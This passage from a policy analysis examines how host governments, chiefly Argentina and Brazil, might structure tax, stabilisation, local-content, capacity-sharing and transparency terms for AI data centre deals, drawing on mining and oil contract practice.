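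Polimetrics argues for taking a share of revenue rather than profit, because a company can shrink a site's profit through internal loans and prices. That is a good argument when the site sells to outsiders, but if its only customer is its parent, the company can also shrink revenue by setting a low internal price.

An oil auditor mainly looks for inflated costs, but a tax inspector in India might have to look for understated ones. Under the 15% rule, taxable profit grows with the Indian company's costs, so the group has a reason to keep costs out of that company's books. It could have the foreign parent own the chips and leave the Indian company with the building, electricity and maintenance. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so this could remove most of the costs on which India's share depends. Argentina's bill would also tax profits at 15%, but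 Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* reports that the bill does nothing about prices between related companies.

The auditor's access to the books is also worth keeping because a company that deducts the cost of its chips from its taxable profit has to show that it bought them. A government can therefore learn from the tax file who owns the chips, how many there are and when they arrived. If the audit clause also required serial numbers, an inspector could check the file against the chips in the racks. Companies that pay no tax have less reason to keep such a file up to date, so a host government that grants a tax holiday should make keeping one a condition of the holiday.

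#### Freezing the law for thirty years

Frederick County froze its zoning laws only for the construction period. The stabilisation clause in Argentina's bill would protect a data centre from tax increases for 30 years from the day it joins the scheme, but still let it benefit from tax cuts. The tax agency would have to prove that a new measure did not raise the investor's burden. The investor could take a dispute to arbitration outside Argentina without going to the local courts first.

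Lou Wells, in his advice for CONNEX, sees no convincing argument for such one-way protection. He describes a case in which a government cut a tax rate from, say, 50% to 25%, then raised it to 35%. The investor claimed the clause now protected the 25% rate. The government won, but only after an expensive arbitration.

It is not quite clear what else Argentina would freeze. DLA Piper's summary of the original bill lists taxes, customs, social security and foreign exchange. Río Negro's *Ley de Cabotaje y Súper RIGI* (2026) adds regulation, and Impacto Castex reports that the freeze also covers environmental laws if a change would hurt a project's profits. On the broadest reading, if a 2031 law made data centres report their largest customers and some customers left as a result, a data centre's owner might have a claim against the state.

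At a Senate hearing in August, reported in El Litoral's *El Senado puso bajo la lupa los recursos*, the economist Guido Sack said the impact study captures only the start of a regime that lasts 30 years. He wanted regular checks because a data centre's demand for water and power does not arrive on the first day. Enrique Viale, an environmental lawyer, asked senators to imagine a Patagonian town with a data centre and a water shortage in 2050. An official from San Juan province replied that the provinces would keep control of their water and continue to regulate the projects. Senator Bruno Olivera defended the 30-year term by citing a century of instability, and gave a copper refinery as an example.

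Olivera has a point about the refinery, which may need decades to repay its investors. But a data centre owner spends most of its money on chips that have to pay for themselves in about four years, so a 30-year freeze would cover seven generations of chips. It would also bind the state while nobody knows what safety rules AI will need. In 2026 alone, the United States changed its rules on chip exports three times. A host that has to offer something could freeze taxes for five years, the length of Brazil's tax breaks for data centres, and renew the freeze when the owner installs new chips. It could keep reporting, security and safety rules outside the freeze.

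The Argentine bill is not law yet. Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026) reports that the lower house passed it in July, but Senate committees changed it in November, so if the Senate approves it, it has to return to the lower house. The government wants Congress to pass it by 31 December.

#### Local content

Local content clauses require a company to use local suppliers or staff. The Senate committees added one to the Argentine bill, with a target of 20% of total investment for national suppliers that can compete on price and quality. According to Perfil, national suppliers would get a price preference of up to 15%, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules on a $1 billion project would rise from $6 million to $20 million.

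These numbers do not fit a data centre well. If IT equipment takes up 80% of a $1 billion project, the company would have to buy everything else the project needs in Argentina to reach 20%. If it paid local suppliers $200 million, at prices 15% above those of imports, it would spend about $26 million more than it would on imports. Paying the maximum fine would be cheaper, unless the company also lost its tax benefits. It would more likely argue that no competitive local supplier existed.

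Jeff Geipel, who leads a programme on mining suppliers at Engineers Without Borders Canada, examined 35 mining and oil contracts for CONNEX and found that "best effort" promises to buy locally are hard to enforce. Price preferences for local suppliers are more specific, but they appear to conflict with World Trade Organization rules. Governments can also require companies to report what they buy locally, but they often don't use the reports. Usage reports from suppliers of computing power would also go unused in a ministry with nobody to read them.

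Local hiring will not help much either. Polimetrics puts the permanent staff of the most automated sites at 20 to 30 people per 100 megawatts. A state would do better to ask the supplier to teach skills that will remain useful if it leaves. Yew and colleagues suggest following Aramco, which now scores its suppliers on training, research and salaries in Saudi Arabia. They would distinguish training in one company's tools from training in skills that work with any supplier. Some trainees could become the inspectors that most governments lack.

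The rules also need to specify where the money is spent. Sack told the Argentine senators that the bill gave double credit for research spending without requiring the research to take place in Argentina. By contrast, *Governo federal suspende impostos para data centers por cinco anos* (Neves, 2026) reports that Brazil's law requires companies to invest, within Brazil, 2% of the value of the equipment they buy with the tax break.

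#### Sharing the railway and the cluster

When a mining company builds a railway, the government may want other companies to use the spare capacity. CONNEX explains that it is hard to determine how much is spare because this depends on how fast, how often and how long the trains run, and the mining company will want to keep some slack. It advises governments to reserve the right to grant access and to have an independent expert measure the capacity.

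For the substation, power line and fibre cables that serve a data centre, a state can copy this clause almost word for word. It works less well for the chips, because the number of spare chips changes by the hour, they may be scattered across the hall, and the operator will say that it needs them in case others fail. Requiring a fixed share of capacity avoids the argument about what is spare. Brazil's law, in force since September, requires data centres that take the tax break to set aside at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Folha de Pernambuco's *Lula sanciona projeto que cria incentivos para instalação de data centers* adds that they can instead give the capacity to public bodies and research institutions, or spend more on research.

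On a site with 10,000 chips, a tenth of the capacity is 8.8 million chip-hours a year, worth about $17.5 million at $2 an hour. If the company sells those hours at the market price, Brazilians get availability but no discount. If it gives them to universities that are not ready to use them, the hours are lost. The company can also spend on research instead, and will do so whenever that costs less. When President Lula signed the law, the government still had to issue the decree with the detailed rules, which could specify who counts the capacity. Argentina's bill instead guarantees that companies will not have a duty to sell output at home like the one some of the country's earlier regimes imposed on gas.

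#### Publishing the contract

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a standard that more than 50 countries follow, requires its members to publish the oil, gas and mining contracts they have signed or changed since 2021. Publishing contracts is the easiest of these practices to apply to computing power because it depends on none of the five premises. Geipel could compare 35 contracts because they were in a public library, but the Federation of American Scientists had to rely mostly on public records requests to get American data centre agreements.

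The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that early and continuous transparency must be a condition of data centre agreements. This could help officials as much as residents, because compute deals have no market standard and a small state negotiating its first one has little idea what others have obtained. A ministry in another country could use the Dutch government's privacy terms with Microsoft as a precedent if it could see the exact wording.

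Suppliers have two reasonable objections to publishing these contracts. A company that gives one government a discount will expect every other government to ask for it, so publication may make discounts rarer. Some details, such as the layout of a site, the names of its administrators or the hours when an agency uses its chips, could also help an attacker. A state can keep these details in a confidential annex and publish the rest, including the price formula, tax breaks, audit rights and penalties. It should be slower to accept that a site's water or electricity use is a trade secret, especially when residents pay for the same pipes and cables.

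The initiative also has companies report what they paid and governments report what they received, so that the two can be compared. A similar comparison would help with chips. The exporter's records show how many went to Malaysia, customs could record how many arrived, and the data centres could declare how many they hold. If a thousand chips went missing, two of the lists would differ, so nobody would have to trust any single party's figures.
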